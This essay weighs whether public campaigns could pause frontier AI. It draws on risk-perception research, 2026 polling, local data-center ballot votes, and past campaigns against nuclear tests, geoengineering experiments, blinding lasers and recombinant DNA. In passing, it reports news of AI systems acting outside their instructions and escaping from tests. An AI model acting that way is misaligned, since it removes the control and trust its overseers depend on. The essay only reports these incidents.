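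Slovic called the first dimension dread risk, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and imposed on them. The other dimension, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood. Nuclear power was at or near the worst end of all nine scales. On Slovic's later map of 81 hazards, fallout from weapons scored high on both dimensions. Nuclear war scored even higher on dread but lower on unknown risk.

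Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to AI in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
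| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |

AI was by far the least familiar of the seven hazards. Its dread score was just above the scale's midpoint of 4, and participants dreaded three of the other hazards more. They thought it less risky overall than everything except browsing the internet. Carbone and colleagues place AI in the quadrant for high unfamiliarity and high dread, where fallout was on Slovic's map. The resemblance is weak, because most of the hazards they tested were also on the high-dread side.

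AI's unfamiliarity may not help campaigners much. Participants who dreaded AI more tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while those who found it more unknown did not (−0.05). A much larger data set also suggests that dread matters most. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) gathered ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy. A single dimension, made up largely of dread and deadliness, was more closely related to perceived risk than any other (a correlation of 0.82). Hussain and colleagues also warn that Slovic's two dimensions may oversimplify how people think about risk.

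The Italian results are a weak guide to feelings about superintelligence. The questionnaire defined generative AI by products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so participants were rating tools that many of them used. The sample was small and came from one country, and the survey included no nuclear hazard for comparison. It also predates the alarm of September 2026.

People also weigh AI's risks against its benefits, whereas strontium-90 in milk offered parents no benefit to weigh. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about 1,100 people in Germany judged 71 statements about what AI might do. The overall value they placed on each development was more strongly related to its perceived benefits (+0.71) than to its perceived risks (−0.50). A companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), reports that the public gave risk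 half as much weight as benefit, and academic AI experts gave it a third as much.

### Extinction is hard to picture

Nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, had not happened, but people could picture it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb did, and that millions of people alive in 1983 remembered the firebombing of cities in the Second World War. A television film about a nuclear attack could draw on those memories, while a film about superintelligence has mostly other films to draw on.

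Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which AI risks would move people to act. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last, below those on inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

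The test only ranks messages against one another, so a message can finish last and still persuade some people. Participants also chose between sentences on a screen, which takes much less commitment than attending a march. And PauseAI's sign-ups in September 2026 followed a warning about extinction, so a message that doesn't move most people may still recruit the most committed activists.

Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that Benjamin Schmidt, a German activist, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, convinced him that uncontrollable AI was no longer a distant prospect. He had studied computer science and could draw that conclusion from a technical advance, whereas parents in St. Louis needed no training to understand the danger of a radioactive tooth.

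Warnings of extinction do not seem to crowd out other worries. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, participants worried more about present problems such as job losses and discrimination, even after reading dramatic warnings about humanity's future. Campaigners can therefore talk about both kinds of harm, but they cannot assume that concern about one will lead to concern about the other.

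### Chatbot deaths, lost jobs and hacking

Of AI's harms, the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots have come closest to provoking the fear that Women Strike for Peace expressed. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI companion. Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. Participants in focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly brought up both boys. Online searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero for years, through the 2023 pause letter and several summits, and rose only when Raine's story broke in August 2025.

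Any parent can picture the victim in these cases, which is not true of extinction. Even before the news about Raine, 69 percent of parents in a five-country survey were worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. But suicide usually has several causes, and a company can dispute how much its product contributed to a particular death. That defense was much harder to make for strontium-90. The fallout was also in nearly every child's milk, whereas parents can keep a chatbot off their child's phone, or at least believe they have done so.

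The obvious remedies are also narrow. Age checks, parental controls and limits on companion apps would address most of these parents' fears, and a company could introduce them all while training a more powerful model. By contrast, ending children's exposure to new fallout required ending open-air nuclear tests.

Job losses affect more people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults between February 17 and March 20 and found that 41 percent of those with jobs worried they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Yet people in the focus groups seldom thought of this as a political problem, and often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A layoff is also hard to trace to AI, because employers cut staff for many reasons. The Montefiore nurses, who had a union, were unusual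 in being able to name the software that replaced their colleagues.

In the summer of 2026, the news covered both AI-driven hacking and AI systems that acted outside their instructions. These incidents are closer than layoffs to what pause campaigners fear, because they involve machines doing damage that nobody wanted or could easily stop. The Italian survey suggests why they may not produce a mass movement. Participants rated malware and stolen passwords as very risky, at about 6.3 out of 7, but dreaded them only moderately, and both were among the most familiar hazards. A breach looks much the same to the person whose password is stolen whether or not an AI carried it out, and they usually respond by changing the password. An AI system that breaks out of a test may alarm engineers without hurting anyone.

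An AI incident that killed people or shut down hospitals could raise dread quickly, as the Bravo nuclear test did. The United States had been testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific since 1946, but the danger of the tests became a worldwide issue only after Bravo's fallout sickened a fishing crew.

### The votes against data centers

Data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are the most tangible part of the industry. They are large, often noisy, and use a lot of local power and water. Residents usually have some legal say over whether companies can build them.

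On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of the total vote went against data centers and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

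The measures varied widely in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio alone. Voters in Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities approved outright bans, while those in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, so a popular project could still go ahead. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

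National polls also show opposition to data centers, though at different levels. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that Gallup results released in May put opposition at 70 percent. The gap may come from the 30 percent of Annenberg respondents who said they were neutral. Among the rest, 49 out of 70, or 70 percent, were opposed.

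The data center votes are the closest parallel in AI politics to the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982. Citizens collected signatures, put a question to voters and won nearly everywhere. But freeze supporters were seeking a change in national arms policy, while the data center votes were mostly about what a company could build in one town.

### Would cleaner data centers satisfy the opponents?

The reasons people give for voting against data centers offer pause campaigners little encouragement that these voters would also support a halt to frontier AI. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility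 bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility, and to a longer struggle over who has to live beside polluting industry.

A company could meet most of these objections and still train just as many models. It could pay for its own power plants, recycle its cooling water, install quieter equipment or build somewhere with fewer neighbors. The 1963 treaty is a discouraging precedent because public interest faded once the tests moved underground. Public interest in AI might fade in the same way if companies built their data centers in the desert and powered them with their own solar farms.

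Local bans could still slow AI development, even if nobody intends them to. Each refusal delays a company, and if enough towns refuse, suitable sites may become scarce and expensive. Forty-odd local votes are far too few to cause that, and Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centers. A statewide halt would matter more, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Even a statewide halt would leave existing sites running and other states free to build.

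Some politicians are trying to join local opposition to data centers with the campaign to pause AI. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers while the government arranges reviews of AI products. The halt would answer local complaints, and the reviews would address the technology itself. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centers a main theme of his campaign. Many residents want a say in decisions that companies have been making without them, and pause campaigners want the same thing on a larger scale.

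The dispute over antiballistic missiles suggests how a local fight can become a national one. In the late 1960s the Army planned to place the missiles near several large cities, and suburban residents objected to having nuclear warheads in their neighborhoods. Scientists who opposed the whole system spoke at the residents' meetings and gave them arguments. In 1969 President Richard Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile fields, which addressed the residents' complaint. But by then members of Congress were listening to the scientists, and that August the Senate came within one vote of stopping the system.

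## Can a movement stop a technology before it has done the harm it fears?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima, but AI pause campaigners fear a catastrophe that has never happened. Critics can fairly ask why anyone should give up a useful technology because of a forecast.

The nuclear freeze movement also acted on a forecast, since no two nuclear-armed superpowers had ever fought each other. But it had much less to prove, because Hiroshima had already shown what the bomb could do and that a government would use it. The only open question was whether Washington or Moscow would start a war, deliberately or by mistake. AI campaigners have to persuade people that companies can build superintelligence, that they would lose control of it, and that losing control would be disastrous. Experts disagree about all three claims.

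A closer comparison for AI pause campaigns is anticipatory movements, which oppose a technology before it is in use or has caused the harm they fear. Several have succeeded without an event like Hiroshima, although they usually stopped an experiment or a single kind of device rather than an industry.

### Two geoengineering tests

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere as large volcanoes do. In 2011 a British university project called SPICE planned to test some of the equipment by pumping about 150 liters of water up a one-kilometer hose attached to a balloon.

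Sixty organizations signed a petition against the test, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. ETC Group, the Canadian environmental organization that promoted the petition, called the project "the Trojan Hose". It objected that the test would send the wrong signal a year after a United Nations conference had adopted a moratorium on geoengineering. Nobody thought the water was dangerous. The research council behind the project postponed the test, and the team canceled it in May 2012.

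Cressey reported in *Canceled* that Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, gave his own reasons for the cancellation. There were no agreed rules for such experiments, and two people had applied for a patent on related technology, one an engineer on the project and the other an adviser to the workshop that produced it. Watson said the team learned of the application only a year into the project. The modeling and laboratory work continued under the same £1.6 million grant.

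Harvard's SCoPEx project met stronger opposition. Its researchers wanted to launch a balloon from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory responsible, said the flight would release no particles and would test only the steering, power and communications. By its estimate, more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019 without attracting similar attention.

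That February the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objected that the technology carried a risk of catastrophe and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. About a month later, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard jointly decided not to fly that year, according to the Saami Council's *Petition*.

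Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever flying the balloon. Its leader, Frank Keutsch, said it was time to pursue other research, while ETC Group (2024) claimed a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. That claim is convincing for 2021, because the researchers accepted that the flight should wait for public consultation in Sweden, but it is weaker for 2024. Harvard also kept its broader program of solar geoengineering research, as Shaw and Stock note in *An Update on SCoPEx*.

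The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that if responsible researchers give up, irresponsible people have more room to act. There was some basis for his concern. In 2022, while SCoPEx was on hold, a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulfur dioxide in Mexico, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

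### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck (1996) writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts on the subject between 1989 and 1991. Governments that opposed any regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

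The Red Cross had no victims of blinding lasers to show the public, so the cover of its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Doctors, veterans' groups and organizations of blind people joined the campaign.

Many governments were indifferent to blinding lasers until the weapons were nearly on sale. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometer away. In January the US delegation had been the only one to oppose a ban outright. Human Rights Watch then published a report on the American laser programs, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense.

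On August 31 the U.S. government approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The next day the secretary of defense, William Perry, announced that the United States would support a ban, and in October the Army received orders to end the program. Meyer recommends looking for this kind of evidence, a weapons decision that is hard to explain without the campaign.

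Governments adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on October 13, 1995, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Doswald-Beck calls it the first prohibition since 1868 of a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. It forbids countries only from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons or disable optical equipment, even if someone is blinded by accident. Ten countries wanted to forbid production as well, but four others objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

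Self-interest helped. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes how experts expected the weapons to cost no more than an ordinary rifle and to spread quickly. The prospect of rich countries soon losing their lead helped persuade their armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge hearings

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment with it. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. The scientists feared the experiments might create new diseases or cause cancer.

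Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, although many of them disliked it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume work under strict guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines worked without a law because scientists felt a professional obligation to follow them and because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, could withhold its money.

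Public protest came later, over Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who spoke for working-class residents and was suspicious of the universities, called a hearing in June 1976 and compared the work to Frankenstein's. Jonathan King, a professor at MIT, testified that the last people he would trust were those who said there was no danger.

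In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required the two strictest levels of containment. It also appointed a review board of nine citizens, none of them research scientists, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

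The board spent months questioning scientists and then recommended that the research go ahead. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and voted nine to none to accept the board's advice, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines and some local rules. It prohibited only the most hazardous experiments.

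The hearings ended up helping business. In *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), Phillip Sharp, who co-founded the drug company Biogen, told GBH News that settled rules removed uncertainty and made Cambridge the perfect place for the company. The outcome is also relevant to Pull the Plug's plan for citizens' assemblies, because ordinary residents who studied the question for half a year and could have recommended a ban chose regulation.

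### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control, began in early 2013 and has not yet produced a treaty. Its supporters argue that machines could not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, would feel no compassion and should not make life-and-death decisions. More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers have signed an open letter about the weapons.

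As with geoengineering, a university quickly yielded to pressure. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a center it ran with an arms company. The institute responded that it would not work on autonomous weapons (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

Governments have been much harder to persuade. In 2015 Human Rights Watch cited the laser ban as a model and hoped that countries would agree to negotiate a treaty by the end of 2016. They still had not agreed when the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026. Partway through that meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced broad support for a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected. Delegates gave up on November 21, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of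 Guardian reporting, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). They settled for a mandate to draft something that may have no legal force. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

Belfield suggested that the campaign against autonomous weapons would struggle to persuade governments while there were no casualty figures. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the campaign against blinding lasers had none either. Both campaigns worked through the same convention, where a single large military power could block the result. In 1995 the United States withdrew its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers, which meant giving up one rifle attachment. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon, so a country that accepts a ban on autonomous weapons gives up much more.

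### Which of these advantages does AI have?

The successful campaigns opposed projects in which little had been invested. SPICE had a modest research grant, and the American laser program had reached 50 prototypes. In 1976, Science for the People's activists in Boston called for a national moratorium so that the risks of gene research could be reassessed before "intellectual and economic investment" in it grew. AI campaigners have missed the chance to act that early, because companies have already spent billions of dollars on frontier models and the data centers that run them.

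Few people would have noticed the loss of blinding lasers or stratospheric balloons, either, because no household used them. But AI products are already in mass use, so anyone who proposes to restrict them has to explain what their users would lose.

The people who could stop these projects were also unusually sensitive to criticism. They worked for universities, public funders, a state-owned company and a city council. Private companies lead frontier AI, and Berg thought the difference between public and corporate science was decisive. In 2008 remarks about Asilomar, quoted by Portside, he advised scientists at public institutions to agree on regulation with the public as early as possible. He warned that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

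Companies sometimes give in to protest. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and two months later the company announced it would not renew the contract. But Google could drop one contract and carry on with its main business, whereas a pause would stop frontier laboratories from doing the work they regard as their main purpose.

Campaigners also had a specific event to oppose. The Saami Council knew when and where the balloon would fly, and Vellucci could call a hearing because Harvard wanted permission to build. But a company can train a frontier model without telling the public when it starts, and the training is over by the time the model is released. The closest equivalent to Harvard's laboratory is a new data center, though most people who oppose data centers do so for reasons other than the models trained there.

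AI campaigns are best placed to argue that the technology is unjust. Saami leaders objected that a rich foreign university had not consulted them, and Vellucci's voters suspected that Harvard would do as it liked. Both complaints apply easily to AI companies, whose own leaders have warned of catastrophic risks that the public never agreed to accept. A campaign doesn't have to rely on injustice, though, since opponents of blinding lasers relied mainly on the weapon's cruelty.

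### Superintelligence has no users yet

Frontier AI compares badly with these cases partly because the comparison treats it as one technology. Chatbots have users, revenue and a record of harm, including the hacking and escapes from tests that made news in 2026. A pause is anticipatory only for systems that companies have not yet built, such as superintelligence, which has no users, revenue or record of harm.

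This suggests a narrow demand like the one in Berg's letter, which named the experiments that worried its signatories and left most of biology alone. A campaign that opposed only the training of more capable models, and left existing ones in service, would take little from today's users. It would also resemble the ban on blinding lasers, which succeeded partly because armies could keep their laser range-finders.

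Delegates in Vienna argued at length over what "specifically designed" to blind should mean, because some lasers could attack both eyes and equipment. The line is harder to draw for AI, because companies train general-purpose models, and the same training run may produce both a better programming assistant and a more dangerous system. The companies also count on revenue from future models to recover what they have already spent, so a ban on the next generation would threaten existing investment. European campaigns against genetically modified crops, which did confront an established industry, may therefore be a better guide to the resistance a pause would meet.

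### No disaster to prove them right

If the disaster that campaigners feared does not happen, their early campaign may have prevented it, or it might not have happened anyway. They therefore find it hard to show that they made a difference, and harder to show that they were right.

The patent dispute might have ended SPICE even without a petition. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that no army had ever used blinding lasers in war, including the armies of countries outside the agreement, and that stigma may have been one reason. But armies may also have found other weapons more useful.

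Recombinant DNA is an awkward case for anyone who favors early restraint, because by 1995 scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, concluded that those who had seen no risk in the work were right. Both had helped organize the Asilomar conference, so they were admitting that their fears had been mistaken. They still defended the caution, because it had few drawbacks and helped the field avoid restrictive national laws, and because officials could relax the guidelines as evidence came in.

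A pause on AI would probably sacrifice more than the few months of research that biologists gave up in the 1970s, so its supporters would need a stronger reason than caution. They can argue that AI could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas scientists could have learned from a laboratory accident in 1975 even if it had made people ill. They can also argue that years of safe experience with weaker models would not show that a much more capable one was safe. These arguments are logically sound, but they could justify stopping almost any powerful new technology unless campaigners also show that the danger is likely.

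The work done during a pause therefore matters. Biologists used their pause to assess hazards and design safer strains of bacteria, and ended it with rules they could revise. The end of SCoPEx left the risks of spraying particles about as uncertain as before. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires scientists to agree on safety. They could reach that agreement only through research on weaker systems, which a pause would have to allow and someone would have to fund.

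## Does the everyday usefulness of AI weaken support for a pause?

Many people who worry about AI also rely on it, whereas supporters of the test ban did not use nuclear weapons in their daily lives. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land.

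These numbers may not mean that pause campaigns will lose support as AI spreads. The argument that they will is that campaigners need the support of people who use AI, and those people will oppose a pause because it would take away something they find useful. But a pause on training would take away less than this argument assumes, and in surveys the heaviest users want AI regulated almost as much as people who never use it.

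### What the test ban and the freeze left in place

Nuclear weapons also had beneficiaries. Many people in the West believed the weapons protected them from attack, a larger benefit than AI's help with everyday tasks such as writing email. Weapons plants also provided jobs in towns such as Oak Ridge. But the protection was invisible and shared by everyone, so people would not have noticed a small reduction in it in their daily work.

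Neither the test ban nor the freeze asked people to give up protection they already had. The 1963 treaty left every warhead in place and let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. The freeze would have eliminated some jobs by closing production lines, but the United States would have kept thousands of warheads. Reagan objected that the freeze would make a Soviet lead permanent, a less alarming charge than that it would leave Americans defenseless.

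Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked for more. It wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The Labour Party fought the 1983 general election on a non-nuclear defense policy and lost heavily. Victory in the Falklands War had helped the government, and a split had weakened Labour, so the result doesn't prove that voters rejected disarmament. But it is harder to persuade people to give up a weapon they think protects them than to forgo a new one.

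### Today's chatbots would survive a pause

AI campaigners can make the same distinction, because a halt to training stronger models would leave existing ones available. If the laboratories had paused in 2023, users would have kept GPT-4 and waited longer for its successors. People usually mind losing something they have more than going without something they never had, so a training pause should provoke less resistance than a ban on chatbots.

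The halt to data center construction that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would affect users more directly than a pause on training alone. Data centers are needed to run models as well as to train them, so existing services could become slower or more expensive if demand kept growing. Even a pause on training alone might lead companies to charge more or show more advertising, because they give away products partly in the hope of selling better ones later.

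The greater loss from a pause would be the benefits of future systems. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, from two surveys that year, whether Americans expected AI to do good or harm in 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected good than harm, by 57 percent to 16. On jobs, 12 percent expected good and 58 percent harm, and on children's safety online, 11 percent expected good and 61 percent harm. So the public is hopeful mainly about future medical discoveries, which a pause might delay.

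One medical benefit of AI is already well documented. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though this difference was not statistically significant. According to ecancer, interim results had also shown a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload.

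A pause on frontier models would not have harmed the women in the trial. The trial used a specialized AI system for reading mammograms, and a campaigner could fairly cite it as the kind of AI that a well-drafted pause would leave alone. That argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which scientists now use across many fields. If stronger models would have sped up the search for a treatment, a pause would delay the treatment, and some patients would die before it became available.

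Nobody can say how many people a pause would harm by delaying medical treatments, because those treatments do not exist yet. This harm is a forecast, like the catastrophe campaigners fear, and deserves the same scrutiny. Campaigners can answer that a pause only postpones the benefits of AI, whereas extinction would end them. But a cure that arrives five years late may be no use to someone who is already ill. The comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the pause would last, so a six-month halt is much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

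### Do people who use AI more want less restraint?

Americans' use of AI has grown even as their opinion of it has worsened. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 51 percent had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Use may not be growing steadily, because the share of people in the Annenberg surveys who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent between the spring and the summer.

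Meanwhile, attitudes toward AI worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39 percent of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. Only 9 percent thought it did more good than harm, and 52 percent thought it did equal amounts of both. The share who thought it did more harm had been 40 percent in 2023, so the rise mostly reversed an earlier improvement.

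Opinions of AI worsened most among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent, then to 47 percent a year later. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern in this age group was still rising in June, while most of the increase among older adults had come between 2021 and 2023.

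Survey data by age suggest that using AI does not make people more relaxed about it. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found that 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older. Yet 48 percent of the younger group expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35 percent of the older group. In every age group, between 61 and 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

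Age is only a rough stand-in for use, because young people have other reasons to worry about AI. Many are looking for their first job, and Gallup found that the share of young people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 provides a better test because it grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users were those who had used it many times or almost every day.

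| Share who agreed | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were much less gloomy about AI than non-users, but they wanted regulation nearly as often. The eight-point difference could be due to chance, since the survey had only 483 heavy users and 253 non-users. The groups hardly differed on data centers, even though heavy users depend on them most. Some optimists also support regulation. In the spring survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" still said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

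Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* supports the same conclusion. In the summer of 2026, 48 percent of people who used AI daily said they were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. Since late 2024, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool had risen from 50 to 72 percent, and the share who said AI made them angry from 19 to 30 percent. Rutgers recruited participants online instead of drawing them at random, so its percentages are less reliable than Pew's or Annenberg's.

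Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use AI, and people who have to use a tool may not miss it. In Pew's February survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it, but only 8 percent said chatbots made them happier. People can value help with a report and still fear what the same technology will do to their job or their children.

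These surveys do not show how heavy users would feel about a pause. The Annenberg question was about regulation, and someone may want stricter rules so that they can keep using AI safely. It is also unclear whether using AI changes people's opinions of it, because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. That tendency would exaggerate the differences between users and non-users, which makes the small gap on regulation more striking.

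### "Slow down" is more popular than "stop"

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances. These views are roughly what one would expect from people who find AI both useful and frightening.

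An October poll for the Associated Press suggests that Americans care more about keeping AI under human control than about promoting innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

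Whether the public would accept a pause depends partly on whether people see it as slowing AI down or stopping it. Temporary pauses have polled well. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent favored one in the summer of 2025 and 16 percent opposed it. The proposed pause covered only systems that could outperform humans at most tasks, which excludes today's products, and would end once stronger regulations were in place. The question also attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower medical research, so the poll probably overstates support.

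The Future of Life Institute (2025) got a similar result in its own survey that October. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total far more than 100 percent, so at least a third of respondents must have backed both. Many people evidently see the two policies as compatible.

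Voters who only want AI to go more slowly may therefore be easy to win over, but they might also accept something weaker than a pause, such as safety rules that don't restrict training runs. The nuclear freeze was slightly more popular in 1983 polls than an AI pause was in Verasight's polling, but Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in 1984.

### Can customers do what voters could not?

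The public buys AI products, so it can boycott them. Opponents of nuclear weapons mostly lacked this tactic because only governments bought the weapons. They could boycott only a weapons maker's other products. In 1986 the American group INFACT called for a boycott of General Electric, which made light bulbs as well as parts for nuclear weapons. INFACT ended the campaign in 1993, after the company sold its aerospace business.

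The AI boycott QuitGPT had a more direct target. It spread at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and its rival Anthropic refused one. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28, to almost four times the previous day's number. The percentage does not show how many people left.

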